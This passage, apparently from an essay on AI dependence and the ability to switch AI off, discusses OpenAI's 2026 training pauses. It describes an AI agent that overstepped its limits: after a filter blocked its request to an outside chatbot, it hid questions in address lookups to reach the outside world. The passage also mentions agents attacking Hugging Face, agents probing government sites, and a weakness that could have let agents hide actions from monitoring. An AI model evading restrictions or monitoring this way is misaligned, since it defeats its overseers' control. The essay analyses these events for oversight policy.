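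Today a householder who doesn't understand the grid can rely on someone who does. AI would have to change something to make dependence irreversible, perhaps by leaving no human expert anywhere. An opaque model wouldn't do this by itself, because engineers who understand the equipment can work without the model, as the water company's engineer could. It would be worse if AI had also designed the equipment and no person had ever learned how it worked, because then no retired expert could come back to help.

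Another possibility is that the systems would change themselves faster than people could learn about them. If a crew practises once a year with a system that alters itself every month, the system will have changed about a dozen times by the next drill. Sienicki and Sienicki express this kind of concern as a gap:

gap = capability of AI systems − society's capacity to control them

The gap between capability and control widens whenever capability grows faster. However, there is no agreed scale for measuring either, and a widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate. Companies can also slow the changes down.

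The most serious further obstacle would be a system that resisted correction, since people might then fail to switch it off even if they were willing to accept the disruption. There is some evidence of AI systems getting around restrictions. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes an incident at OpenAI on 20 September 2026. During training, an AI agent had to identify a person from clues in a blog post, using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it tried to reach an outside chatbot, and OpenAI's filter blocked the request.

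The agent then found that the system for looking up internet addresses could still reach the outside world. It hid a question in an address lookup, and the chatbot replied that the capital of France was Paris. The agent sent 18 more questions the same way, most of them containing clues from its task. OpenAI said its training already penalised such behaviour correctly.

The incident shows that a restriction can fail because a system looks for ways around it, which the water company's float switch would never do. It doesn't show that the agent had aims of its own, since the agent was pursuing a task that people had set and didn't try to prevent anyone from switching it off. The training run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, and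 a control room might not have that long.

### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI's response is a small test of whether a company can still manage a pause in its AI work. It ended the affected training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed the repair and tested its defences further. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, training and "internal inference", the company's own use of its models, resumed on 1 October.

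This was the company's second pause in three months. In August, after its agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on customer-facing products continued. The new safeguards increased the computing needed for some parts of training by an average of 20%, and that increase lasts much longer than the two-week pause.

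The pauses are evidence against the strongest claims about competition. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that voluntary pauses by industry could not change the race to build more capable AI, but a leading company accepted both a delay and a lasting expense. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again.

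But 11 days is 3% of a year, and OpenAI stopped because of failures in its own controls that had already become public or were about to. The race continued. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) had noted that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic were slowing some of their work but that neither was stopping. After the September pause, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

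The pauses reveal much less about dependence, because few people outside OpenAI seem to have relied on what it stopped. The phrase "internal inference" suggests that the September pause mainly affected the company's own researchers, although OpenAI's description doesn't make clear whether any customers lost a service. In the switch-off calculation, the daily harm was delayed research, and the experts needed for the repair already worked at OpenAI. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and utilities already used every day would be a harder test. OpenAI would still make the decision, but much of the harm would fall on people who had no say in it.

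OpenAI also relied on AI to end the pause. Teams of its agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws in software that many other companies use. Human testers might have needed much longer. People outside the company could still inspect its defences. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.
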